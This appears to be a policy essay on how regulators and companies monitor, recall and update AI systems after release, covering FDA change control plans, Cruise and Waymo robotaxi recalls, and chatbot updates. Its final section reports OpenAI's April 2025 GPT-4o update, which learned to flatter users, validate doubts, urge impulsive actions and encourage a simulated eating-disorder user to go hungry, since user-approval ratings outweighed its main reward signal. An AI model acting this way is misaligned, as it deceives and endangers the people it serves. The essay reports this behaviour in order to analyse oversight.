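The first part, the description of modifications, lists the changes the company intends to make. The FDA recommends keeping the list short and making each change specific enough to test. For each change, the company states how often it expects to make it, whether software will make it automatically or people will be involved, and whether every customer will get the same version. A plan can allow different versions for different hospitals, which would help with a product like Epic's sepsis alarm, whose best threshold varied widely between hospitals.

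The modification protocol sets out how the company will carry out each change, from collecting data and retraining the model to testing and releasing it. It lists what will trigger retraining, such as a set amount of new data or evidence of drift. The company has to decide in advance how well the retrained model must perform, and keep the test data away from the people developing the model. The test data should generally come from hospitals that did not supply training data.

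The company tests each new version against both the previous version and the one the FDA originally authorised. The second comparison prevents a slow decline in performance. If each version only had to come within one percentage point of the previous one, ten updates could lower the share of cases caught by ten points without any of them failing the test.

The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, including the risk of bias against some patients. A company should use it to catch any update that improves a model overall but harms some patients, as in Siddappa and colleagues' study of emergency visits.

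### Which changes qualify

A plan can cover retraining on new data of the same type from the patients the device is meant for. It can also cover new sources of the same type of data, such as another make of scanner, a few new inputs, and better performance for a group within the original patient population. Every change must keep the device within its intended use and should maintain or improve its safety or effectiveness. The FDA thinks most changes to a device's indications, meaning the conditions and patients it is for, are too hard to judge in advance.

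The agency illustrates the boundary with hypothetical devices, including these five.

| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms | A claim that it predicts instability before it begins |
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Use on phones whose cameras meet a stated minimum | Use with heat-sensing cameras, or a version for patients |
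| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for a listed group of patients | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
| Ultrasound assistant | Retraining to detect abnormalities more accurately | A label claiming better results in a subgroup of children |
| Feeding-tube checker for X-rays | Retraining to catch more misplaced tubes | Detection of collapsed lungs as well |

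Several of the changes in the last column could help patients, but they still need an application because the FDA has not reviewed the methods that would show they work. The ventilator example is the strictest. The change was on the company's list, but the company could not make it under the plan because it had also changed how it determined the right answer.

*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* objects that makers of innovative devices often cannot foresee the changes they will need. This limit is real but matters less for drift than for other triggers. A plan written in 2019 could not have mentioned COVID-19, but it could have included retraining on recent hospital patients whenever performance fell. Planning in 2019 for a change in medical policy, such as the removal of race from the kidney formula, would have been much harder because the company would have had to guess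 what the profession would decide.

### From new data to release or rejection

The FDA gives an example of a plan for intensive-care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen from a bedside monitor and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The company wants fewer false alarms without missing many more unstable patients. Its plan therefore requires a statistically significant fall in the false-alarm rate, and a sensitivity (the share of unstable episodes the software catches) no more than a set margin below the original's. The FDA uses letters in place of numbers, but if the original caught 90% of episodes and the margin were three percentage points, the retrained version would have to catch at least 87%.

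The company first collects new patient data by the method in the plan and sets some aside for testing. It retrains the model on the rest, then runs the new version on the test data. Suppose false alarms fall from ten per patient per day to six, a clear improvement, and the new version catches 890 of 1,000 episodes, or 89%. The true rate could be somewhat lower, so the company calculates a 95% confidence interval. If it treats the 90% baseline as exact, the lower end of the interval is 87.1%, and the model passes because this is just above the 87% limit.

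With only 200 episodes in the test data, the same 89% would have failed, because the lower end of the interval would have been 84.7%. A company that wants to use its plan therefore needs a steady supply of cases with confirmed diagnoses. For rare conditions, collecting enough of them may take longer than a new application would.

Once the retrained model passes its tests, the company updates the device's labelling, tells users about the change and records it in its quality system, the set of procedures that device makers must follow. It does not send the FDA a new application. The agency recommends that the labelling explain what changed, how the device now performs and what data the company used. This should help hospitals know when a vendor has changed a model, though the FDA lets each company propose whether customers can decline an update.

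If the model fails its test and the company cannot resolve the failure, the company must record the failure and not release the change. It may repeat the test if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted file. Releasing a failed model would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA could seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

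These rules have two weaknesses. First, the guidance sets no limit on how often a company may retrain a model and try again. If a model with no real improvement has a 5% chance of passing by luck, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. The FDA asks companies that reuse test data how they will stop developers from learning too much about it. Sunaryono's research on false improvements suggests that reviewers should press for a good answer.

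The other weakness is that the old model stays in use if the retrained one fails its test. If the company was retraining because the old model had deteriorated, patients are no safer. The FDA asks companies how they would respond to unexpected poor performance and whether they have criteria for rolling back an update, but returning to an earlier version is unlikely to fix drift. The company still has to decide separately whether to restrict the device or withdraw it.

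Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring, has been through this process. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. The company kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version was no worse than the old one within subgroups.

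### Few companies have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had such a plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 90% of those plans had a public list of modifications and 72% had all four elements the researchers looked for, including a plan for notifying users. A hospital buying a device whose plan lacked any of the four would have had to ask the company for the missing details.

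*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher rate, with 28 plans among 168 devices from 2024, or 16.7%. The two studies are hard to reconcile. If both were right, the other devices from 2023 to 2025 would have had only 15 plans in total, a rate of about 2%, even though the final guidance came out at the end of 2024. The researchers probably counted devices or plans differently. In both studies, more than four in five new devices had no plan.

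Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers remain unidentified. Some companies may not intend to retrain, so a plan would be wasted effort. Others may not want to commit to a test years before they know what data they will have. Even so, a proposed reform of EU device law would introduce such plans, and in August 2026 an international forum of device regulators finalised principles for them, as Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

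### Duties to report harm and corrections

Manufacturers must still report harm when a plan lets them change a device without a new application. Part 803 of the FDA's regulations covers deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, and Part 806 covers corrections and removals. Both apply whether or not the device uses AI.

| Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to | 30 calendar days after learning of it |
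| Manufacturer | A malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to death or serious injury if it happened again | 30 calendar days after learning of it |
| Manufacturer | Any such event that calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | 5 working days after learning that action is needed |
| Hospital or similar facility | A death that the device may have caused or contributed to | 10 working days, to the FDA and the manufacturer |
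| Hospital or similar facility | A serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to | 10 working days, to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown |
| Manufacturer | A correction or removal made to reduce a risk to health, or to remedy a legal violation that may pose one | 10 working days after starting it |

Hospitals may report malfunctions that have hurt nobody, but they do not have to. Doctors' offices do not have to report at all. The manufacturer therefore depends on customers choosing to complain about near misses that could warn it of a serious fault.

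In FDA rules, the word "recall" covers both removals and corrections. A correction is a repair, modification, adjustment or relabelling that leaves the device where it is. If a company finds that its software mixes up two patients' scans and sends out a patch, the patch can count as a recall even though every hospital keeps the device. A change is a recall if it fixes a product that breaks the law, for example because the product is dangerous or does not perform as its label claims. An update that only improves a sound product is not a recall.

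The same retraining could therefore be a routine improvement or a recall, depending on why the company did it. A plan might let the company release the new model without an application, but if the old model was putting patients at risk, the company would still have to report the correction within ten working days. Most recalls are voluntary, but the FDA can order one when there is a reasonable probability that a device would cause death or serious harm to health.

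### Why reports miss a gradual decline

These rules work best when something identifiable goes wrong. A model that slowly becomes less accurate may never produce such an event. Suppose software checks 10,000 scans a year, of which 100 show a disease, and its sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. It now misses 20 cases a year instead of 10. Each miss looks just like the misses the FDA accepted when it authorised the device, and a doctor who sees one cannot tell that the rate has doubled.

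*AEGIS* states that the FDA's adverse-event database cannot capture gradual degradation because degradation is not a reportable event. This is slightly too strong, since a missed diagnosis can be reportable if it contributes to a serious injury. But to detect degradation from these reports, someone would have to suspect the software, submit a report and compare the number of reports with the number of scans, which the database does not record.

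The form also makes it hard to record what went wrong with a model. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* asked the agency to update its reporting system to deal with bias, drift and hallucinations (false content generated by a model). The association complained that the only categories were malfunction, injury or death. A better form would help investigators sort reports, but failures that nobody noticed would still go unreported.

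### Recalls of AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found that 60 (6.3%) had been recalled. These devices accounted for 182 recalls, because some had several and the study counted each pairing of a device with a recall number separately.

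| Cause given by the manufacturer | Recalls | Units affected |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement error | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 |

The figures do not show how often the AI model caused the problem. Many AI devices combine a model with ordinary hardware and software. A physical hazard is unlikely to come from the model, and even a measurement error may come from a sensor. If a company noticed drift and recalled a device for it, the recall would probably be counted among the diagnostic errors, because the study has no category for drift.

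Seventy-nine of the recalls (43%) came within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues describe as about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because many AI devices were only a few years old in 2024 and had not had time for a late recall. The study's survival analysis, which allows for this by following each device only for as long as it had been on the market, estimates that 3.4% of devices have a first recall within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five. The risk is therefore highest in the first year, which suggests that many of the faults were present at release and did not develop through drift.

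The study also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, meaning tests on data from patients (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7, adjusted for company type, clearance period and medical specialty). The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies, which made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. Large companies may also sell more units and have more staff to find and report faults, so they could have more recalls even if their products are no worse.

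Because this observational study relied on public summaries, it cannot prove that validation prevents recalls. Some companies may have tested their devices without mentioning it. The count also leaves out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so a company that quietly fixed its model would look safer than one that reported the same fix. More than half of the recalls, 108, were still open at the end of the study, 20 of them after more than three years.

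Lee and colleagues propose requiring prospective tests, or clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirmatory data. Lapsing clearances would give a device an expiry date, like the one discussed for the sepsis alarm, and would require the company that profits from the model to show that it still works. They could also remove useful devices from small markets where confirmatory data are expensive to collect.

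### Should monitoring be compulsory?

Adverse-event reports and recalls do not measure how well a device works for its current patients. *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices* (Paulsen, 2024), a set of FDA slides, quotes an article in which three agency leaders, including the then commissioner Robert Califf, argued for monitoring AI where people use it. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to do this. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists the topics, including performance measures, data sources and triggers for reassessing a device. Comments closed on 1 December 2025.

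Manufacturers mostly opposed new rules. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes the trade groups AdvaMed and MDMA and the device maker Olympus, all of which argued that the existing quality-system rules are enough. Those rules require companies to collect feedback, handle complaints, control faulty products and make improvements. A separate framework for AI would duplicate this work, and a company making both a scanner and the software inside it might have to run two systems for one product.

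The argument is persuasive for faults that users can see. Nurses at Michigan complained about their alarm within weeks because they could hear it going off. But a radiologist whose software fails to flag a scan may hear nothing more about that patient, and so have no reason to complain. Companies could use their existing quality systems to find such failures by regularly comparing outputs with confirmed diagnoses, but a general duty to monitor feedback leaves them largely free not to.

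Compulsory monitoring would also have drawbacks. A duty on companies would achieve little unless hospitals supplied the patients' diagnoses. A small hospital may see too few cases of a disease to measure a device's accuracy. Coleman (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, proposes limiting extra surveillance to devices that have unpredictable outputs and could cause meaningful harm, leaving the rest to the general safety rules.

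Concentrating on serious harm makes sense, but predictability is a riskier criterion. Epic's first sepsis model was predictable in the sense that the same input always produced the same output, yet Michigan still switched it off. A better criterion would be whether anyone would notice if the device became less accurate, since ordinary complaints will miss failures that nobody notices.

The present rules also give companies a reason to leave their models unchanged. Under the 2022 law, the FDA can attach performance requirements to a change control plan and require notice if the device stops working as intended under the plan. The agency also expects companies with plans to describe how they will monitor their devices. A company that never changes its model can avoid these conditions, even though an unchanged model is more exposed to drift. If the FDA wants more companies to adopt plans, it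 could ask companies without them to monitor comparable devices in a similar way.

Congress has not settled whether the FDA needs new powers. Its funding law for 2026 gave the agency 90 days to report on any changes in authority it would need to oversee how AI devices perform after release. In June 2026, the Congressional Research Service said groups were still divided, with some seeking new powers for the agency and others content with its existing ones. A Senate committee report in February praised change control plans and criticised the agency's framework as outdated, according to *US Senate Mandates New Tailwinds for AI/ML Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a commentary by Innolitics, a consultancy that advises device makers.

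The FDA then published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, such as chatbots that talk to patients. The agency suggested testing their competence in a way loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify, and outlined several forms of monitoring that would become stricter as the risk increased. It accepted comments until 19 October 2026. As of June, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any devices of this kind, so the roughly 1,450 devices already authorised remain under the general rules.

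## Driverless cars: software recalls and suspended permits

Unlike the maker of a medical device, a company can change its driving software without first getting federal permission. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety agency, intervenes mainly when a product turns out to be defective. States decide who may run driverless cars on their roads, and some, including California, issue permits that they can suspend.

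In a bulletin on automated vehicles, NHTSA (2016) considered software and software updates to be "motor vehicle equipment", so the ordinary law on defects applies to them. If engineers know what causes a hazard, the software is defective even if it has never failed on the road. If nobody knows the cause, more than a trivial number of failures is enough to show a defect. The defect must also pose an unreasonable risk to safety. This is a judgment about future harm, so the agency does not have to wait for an injury.

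Either the manufacturer or NHTSA can decide that a safety defect exists. Under the U.S. Code, the government can make a final decision only after the manufacturer has had a chance to argue against it, so pressing the company to act is usually quicker. The manufacturer must report the defect within five working days of the decision that it affects safety, according to NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020). In practice, a company can investigate a fault for weeks, and even repair it, before it has to file anything.

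In a recall, the manufacturer must repair the product, replace it or refund the price. For driving software, as for medical software, the remedy is usually a repair. The company can send a software update to the whole fleet over a mobile network while the cars stay in service. A recall can look odd when the company owns every car. In May 2025 Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, recalled software because its cars had hit gates and chains. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* covered only versions older than a November 2024 release, so the company had begun replacing the recalled software six months earlier.

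Such a recall still puts the company's account of the fault and the date of the repair on public record. But one of the law's main sanctions has little effect when the company owns the cars. Under *49 USC 30120*, a manufacturer that fails to repair a vehicle adequately within a reasonable time must replace it or refund the price. This helps someone who bought a faulty car, but a robotaxi company would be paying the refund to itself.

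### The crash-reporting order

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes. For driverless cars, the order covers crashes in which the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. According to NHTSA, the company must report such a crash if someone died or went to hospital, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user was hit, an airbag opened, a vehicle needed towing, or property damage reached a set threshold.

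Until 16 June 2025, companies had to report the most serious crashes within a day and update the report ten days later. An amendment then extended the one-day deadline to five days, as Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA announce autonomous vehicle framework* explains. Reports of less severe crashes are due monthly. NHTSA also set a minimum level of damage for reporting minor crashes and stopped asking for monthly reports from companies that had no crashes.

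Under a one-day deadline, NHTSA learns of a crash quickly, but often before the company knows what happened. A company with five days to report has less excuse for leaving something out, and it can still contact the agency sooner. When a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, Waymo contacted NHTSA that day, and the agency received the formal report on 28 January.

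The order does not cover dangerous driving that causes no crash. If a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus while children are getting off but does not hit them, the company does not have to report it. This gap mattered in Waymo's case. The order did apply in the case of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, but the company filed an incomplete report.

### Cruise: a driving fault and a reporting fault

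On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, but it hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and did not recognise that she was under the car.

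A careful human driver might also have hit her, but would probably not have driven on. Driving on was therefore the clearest fault in Cruise's software, and regulators did not hear about it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Staff planned to rely on the video to show the dragging, but connection problems interfered and nobody mentioned it aloud. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

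California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said Cruise had shown it the footage only up to the car's first stop. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the rest of the video on 13 October. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not conclude that employees had set out to deceive them.

| Date | Response | What it addressed |
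|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's permits for driverless cars | Both: it calls the cars unsafe and accuses Cruise of misrepresenting safety information |
| 26 October 2023 | Cruise stops its driverless cars in every city | Both |
| 7 November 2023 | Cruise recalls the software in 950 cars | The driving fault |
| June 2024 | California's utilities commission settles for $112,500 | The incomplete account |
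| September 2024 | NHTSA imposes a $1.5 million penalty and closer supervision | The incomplete reports |
| November 2024 | Cruise admits to filing a false report and agrees to a $500,000 criminal fine | The incomplete reports |

Cruise dealt with the driving fault fairly easily, at least formally, by changing the software so that a car would stay where it was after a similar collision. It filed the recall five weeks after the crash. Cruise estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would have happened once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. All the fines, about $2.1 million in total, were for information the company had left out. They were small compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise.

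Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more than the recall did. In 2024, Cruise returned to public roads only with human drivers behind the wheel, and that December General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. The company cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the collision was not the only reason. The driverless service never resumed, so the public never found out whether the update worked.

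The missing information also made a narrower response harder. To decide whether the cars could keep running while Cruise fixed them, the DMV needed to know what had gone wrong and how often it might happen again, and Cruise held nearly all the evidence. If Cruise had described the whole crash on the first day, its estimate of one such crash in 10 million miles or more might have supported a short suspension.

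### Waymo's recalls

Waymo had issued six recalls by June 2026, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). The table compares the latest three, based on Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

| Recall | Cars | Fault | Limits on driving | Software fix |
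|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | The car stops or slows for a school bus, then drives on too early | None reported | 5 to 17 November 2025 |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | On faster roads, the car slows for flood water but may not stop | From 20 April, the day of the incident | Still in development when Waymo filed |
| Freeway construction, June 2026 | 3,871 | The car enters construction zones at speed | Freeway driving restricted from 19 May; it began to resume on 25 June | 16 to 29 June 2026 |

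A software update caused the school-bus fault. Waymo had designed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out. The old version had the same rule against blocking but not this fault. Waymo might have been able to go back to that version, but it wrote a new fix and did not say in its report whether it had considered a rollback.

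Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and on 30 October a company committee approved an urgent fix, which reached the last affected car on 17 November. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, according to NHTSA, so the fleet covered roughly 16 million miles between the first known case and the end of the repair. The company decided to call the fix a recall on 2 December, after the repair was complete.

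NHTSA opened an investigation in October after the media showed a Waymo car in Atlanta going around a stopped school bus. In Austin, Texas, where school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, the school district documented 19 violations. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in one of them, a car stopped briefly, then continued while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

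The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads around schools during arrival and dismissal until it could be sure they would obey the law, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 24 November, Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had complied and whether it planned a recall. Texas did not yet require a driverless permit like California's, so the state had no permit to suspend. Waymo's cars stayed on the road during the recall, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo issues voluntary recall after recorded issues in Texas* (2025).

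### Did the school-bus update work?

In December 2025, Austin school officials reported at least three violations after 17 November, according to The Washington Times (2025). Waymo's recall report, filed the same week, listed 12 related citations, the last on 14 November.

A later case shows that a violation can recur for a different reason. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus that was picking up students. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates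 accidents and makes recommendations.

Waymo's November fix was meant to stop the car from putting courtesy to the bus ahead of the duty to wait. It would not have prevented this violation, because the car had waited and then received a wrong answer. A company can therefore repair the fault it described and still leave children in the same danger. Regulators can test a fix better by counting how often the cars illegally pass school buses than by checking whether the company corrected a particular piece of code. The law allows this, since NHTSA can rely on a product's record of failures without identifying their cause.

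The same thing happened with construction zones. In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway works in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned about and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again until it could find and address the root causes.

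On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether a recall remedy was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that, according to the agency, most of the school-bus incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. NHTSA closed its original investigation and will now examine the fix and the causes of the later incidents. A query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

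Even if most of the incidents came after the fix, the weekly rate could still have fallen. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished the fix, while the period afterwards could run to almost a year. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the eight weeks before the fix and 25 in the 35 school weeks after it. The weekly rate would have fallen by about 70%. NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, so nobody outside can calculate the actual rates.

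Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March. That is compatible with NHTSA's statement if most of the later incidents happened during the winter. This timing would be encouraging, and would suggest that the November update was not enough but that later changes reduced violations. However, the period since March includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and issues one.

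Waymo tested its own fix before releasing it, and nobody outside the company had to approve the results. The best independent check came from the cameras on Austin's school buses, which were installed to catch human drivers. NHTSA announced its review of the remedy nearly a year after Waymo had finished installing it. Under a faster system, Waymo would report every school-bus violation it found for some months after the recall, including those without a crash, along with the number of stopped buses its cars had encountered. The agency could then calculate the failure rate before and after the update.

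### What a better average record can justify

Robotaxi companies argue that their cars crash less often than human drivers and that taking them off the road would therefore make people less safe. In figures reported around the December 2025 recall, Waymo claimed 80% fewer crashes that cause injury and 91% fewer that cause serious injury, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. It also claimed 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians.

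These are Waymo's own calculations, but if they are even roughly right, they are a good argument against stopping the whole fleet for a minor fault. On trips where human drivers would have 100 injury crashes, Waymo's cars would have about 20, according to Waymo's figure. If the fleet stopped and every passenger switched to a human-driven car, there could be 80 more injury crashes. The real number would be lower, because some people would walk, take a bus or stay at home.

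The argument is much weaker against a restriction. If 3% of the trips took place near schools when children were arriving or leaving, and the risk were spread evenly, keeping Waymo's cars away from schools at those times would add at most two or three of those 80 crashes. That increase would have to be weighed against the risk to children from a fault already known to occur there.

An average over millions of miles is also a poor measure of how cars handle a rare situation. Cars spend a tiny share of their time beside stopped school buses, so they could handle every one of them badly without much effect on the overall crash rate. Waymo reported no collisions from this fault, which is reassuring, but one child stepping out at the wrong moment could change that, and the law does not require regulators to wait for a collision. In its 2016 bulletin, NHTSA cited a court ruling that even an "exceedingly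 small" number of expected injuries can be unreasonable if the hazard is serious enough.

Human drivers break this law too. In the January incident in Austin, five other vehicles passed the same bus, and Waymo considered how often human drivers do so before it decided on a recall. The comparison helps in judging how dangerous the fault is, but it is a poor reason to leave the fault alone. A software error affects thousands of cars, and a single update can correct them all far more quickly than people's driving habits can be changed.

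### When to stop the fleet

Waymo's later recalls show that a company can restrict its cars before it has a fix. On 20 April 2026, the same day a car drove into flood water, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its fleet away from faster roads likely to flood. NHTSA accepted the restriction as an interim remedy and required an amended report describing the final one. The freeway restriction lasted more than five weeks, during which Waymo's cars could still use other streets.

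Waymo should have done something similar for school buses in October 2025, once it knew the cause. The danger was largely confined to certain hours on school days, when the company could have kept its cars off routes with frequent bus stops. It could have lifted the restriction only after cars running the new software with a safety driver on board had gone several weeks without a violation. That would have tested the fix without relying on children to stay out of the way.

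This would not have worked for Cruise because its fault could appear after a collision on any street at any time, leaving no obvious place or hour to avoid. Regulators had to either stop the driverless cars or accept the risk until the update was ready. Cruise's estimate suggests that the risk over a few weeks was small. But the possible injury was severe, Cruise gave the estimate only with the recall, and it had already left out the most important fact about the crash. Stopping the whole fleet was the right decision given what California knew in October 2023.

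## Chatbots that harmed some users: rollback, retirement and a ban on minors

The United States has recall procedures and operating permits for driverless cars, but not for chatbots. A government order took two of the AI company Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, but otherwise makers have mostly decided for themselves whether to change or withdraw a chatbot. Harm from a chatbot may also be harder for them to notice than a car crash, because a user whom the chatbot encouraged in a bad decision may still rate the conversation highly.

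### OpenAI's April 2025 update

Good ratings helped cause the best-documented failure of this kind. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault that engineers call sycophancy. OpenAI said it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which the model encouraged a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder to go hungry, after the user asked for such encouragement.

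OpenAI first blamed the failure on too much attention to short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April. The programmer Simon Willison, who had called that account "relatively thin", welcomed OpenAI's fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), in *2nd May 2025* (Willison, 2025).

In its fuller account, OpenAI describes how it trains such updates. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward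 signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in how the signals are weighted can do this. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval carries 20% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, at 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery although nobody chose that as a goal.

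OpenAI had four kinds of check before release, and none of them stopped the update.

| Check | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Results looked good, but no release test measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | The tests that could block a release looked mostly for harm by malicious users |
| Expert testers | Some said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy |
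| Trial with a small share of users | The users seemed to like the new model |

OpenAI trusted the good trial results over the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The trial was weak evidence against their concerns because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that the update had trained the model to earn, so a model that had learned to please users would score well.

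OpenAI acted quickly once the update was public. Staff watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that the model's behaviour was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model reads before every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version, spreading it over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Waymo took eight weeks to complete its school-bus repair, but it wrote a new fix instead of going back to an earlier version.

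OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults, including faults of personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, try some updates on volunteers first, and give more weight to hands-on testing. These changes address the causes of the problem. But OpenAI did not say how much unease among testers would stop a launch, and the same people will be tempted again to release a popular update that feels slightly off.

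### Updates that nobody announces

OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the April update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models cannot prepare for changes they don't know about.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) measured how well providers disclose such changes. It defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience and is not publicly disclosed. The change need not involve the model's parameters. A provider can instead change the system prompt, a safety filter, the documents the model looks up, or the rule that decides which model answers a request.

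Their scorecard has 29 questions about topics such as version names, release notes, retirement policies and whether published safety tests refer to the version in service. One researcher scored nine providers using public documents and ordinary access to their models, and saved a passage of evidence for each score. The other then audited the evidence. They also used four separate criteria to score seven companies that host other firms' models.

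The nine providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI had the most points (23) and Meta the fewest (8). Cohere had a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI (62.9% against 62.2%) because some questions did not apply to Cohere.

| What providers disclose | How many do |
|---|---|
| Dated or versioned names for their models | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| Which changes in the release notes affect safety | 2 of 9 |
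| The exact version running in their chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| A way for outsiders to confirm that the model in service is the one tested | 0 of 9 |

Providers publish many safety results, but customers cannot confirm that those results describe the model they are paying for. Abraham and Bucknall argue that providers choose not to make this possible, since the hosting company Replicate already labels each model with a code computed from its contents, which lets customers check that the model has not changed.

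The scores are limited because one person assigned them, the researchers could not access some of Meta's service, and the points measure disclosure rather than the number of silent updates. A provider that changed its models every week and documented each change could therefore outscore one that never changed anything and documented nothing.

Silent updates make a deployer's own monitoring much harder to interpret. Suppose a bank uses a hosted model to answer customers, and staff check 500 answers a month. They normally find about 20 errors (4%). Halfway through March the provider changes the model, and the error rate doubles. The bank finds about 30 errors in March, which could almost be chance, and about 40 in April. It must then work out whether customers have begun to ask harder questions or the model has got worse. If the provider had given notice, the bank could have tested the new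 version on a fixed set of old questions and found out on the first day whether the model had got worse.

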